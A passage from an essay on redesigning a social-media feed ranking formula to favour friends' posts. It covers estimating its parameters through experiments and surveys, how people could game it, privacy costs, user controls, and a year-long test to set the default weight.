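The baby photo ranks last by engagement alone but first when the friendship term is included. The husband's post gains little, although he is the person closest to her, because she has already seen four of his posts this week and will talk to him tonight. If the school friend posts an equally good photo the next day, n rises to 1, the friendship term halves to 0.55, and the total of 0.85 puts the new photo just below the video, which leaves room for someone else's post.

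The platform already has E and n. It could get V from its current surveys, but the estimate would be inaccurate because the correlation is only 0.2.

Estimating U requires an experiment. The platform would move a small random share of friends' posts far down the feed, then compare how often viewers wrote to the friend when the post was moved and when it wasn't. If 5 percent would write anyway and 6 percent do so after seeing the post, detecting the difference takes about 8,100 viewers in each group. No single friendship provides that much data, so the platform would have to train a model on many similar pairs of friends, and the model would be wrong about some of them. The platform should exempt posts about deaths and serious illness so that the experiment doesn't cause anyone to miss a funeral. It would also have to ask some viewers about phone calls and visits, which it can't observe.

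B is the hardest to obtain. The platform could ask a sample of posters how much a friend's message had meant to them. Burke and Kraut's results suggest that posters would rate written messages from close friends higher than likes. But no survey can establish how many worthwhile posts for a viewer equal one comforting message for a friend. Someone has to decide that, as someone at Facebook decided that a comment was worth 30 likes.

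People would learn to exploit the formula. A post that says only "I can't believe this happened" will prompt a dozen worried messages, which gives it a high U. If friends get tired of such posts, V will fall, but probably not by enough to offset the messages. The platform could limit how much U × B adds to any one post's score and leave out ready-made replies that people send with a tap.

Using the formula also intrudes on people's privacy. To estimate U, the platform must know that one person wrote to another, though not what they wrote. To estimate B, it needs people's opinions of their friends' messages, and a feed that used individual answers could reveal those answers. Using averages for broad kinds of friendship, such as old friends who live far apart, would protect privacy better but make the estimates somewhat less accurate.

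A viewer could reasonably object to a company deciding that she should see a baby when she would rather watch a video. One reply is that the company already makes such decisions when it sets the weights in E. It could also let her set λ herself, even to 0, and never promote anyone she has muted. These controls matter most in cases like that of the former boyfriend in Gilbert and Karahalios's study, where more contact might hurt. But so few people change their settings that the default λ would apply to nearly everyone.

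The default should therefore depend on a long test. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, but the friendships in Roberts and Dunbar's study faded over 18 months, so a year is probably the minimum. The platform would raise λ for everyone in some towns or universities and for no one in others, then ask both people in a sample of friendships how close, supported, and lonely they felt. If friends with the new feed wrote to each other more but felt no closer or better supported after a year, λ should go back to 0.
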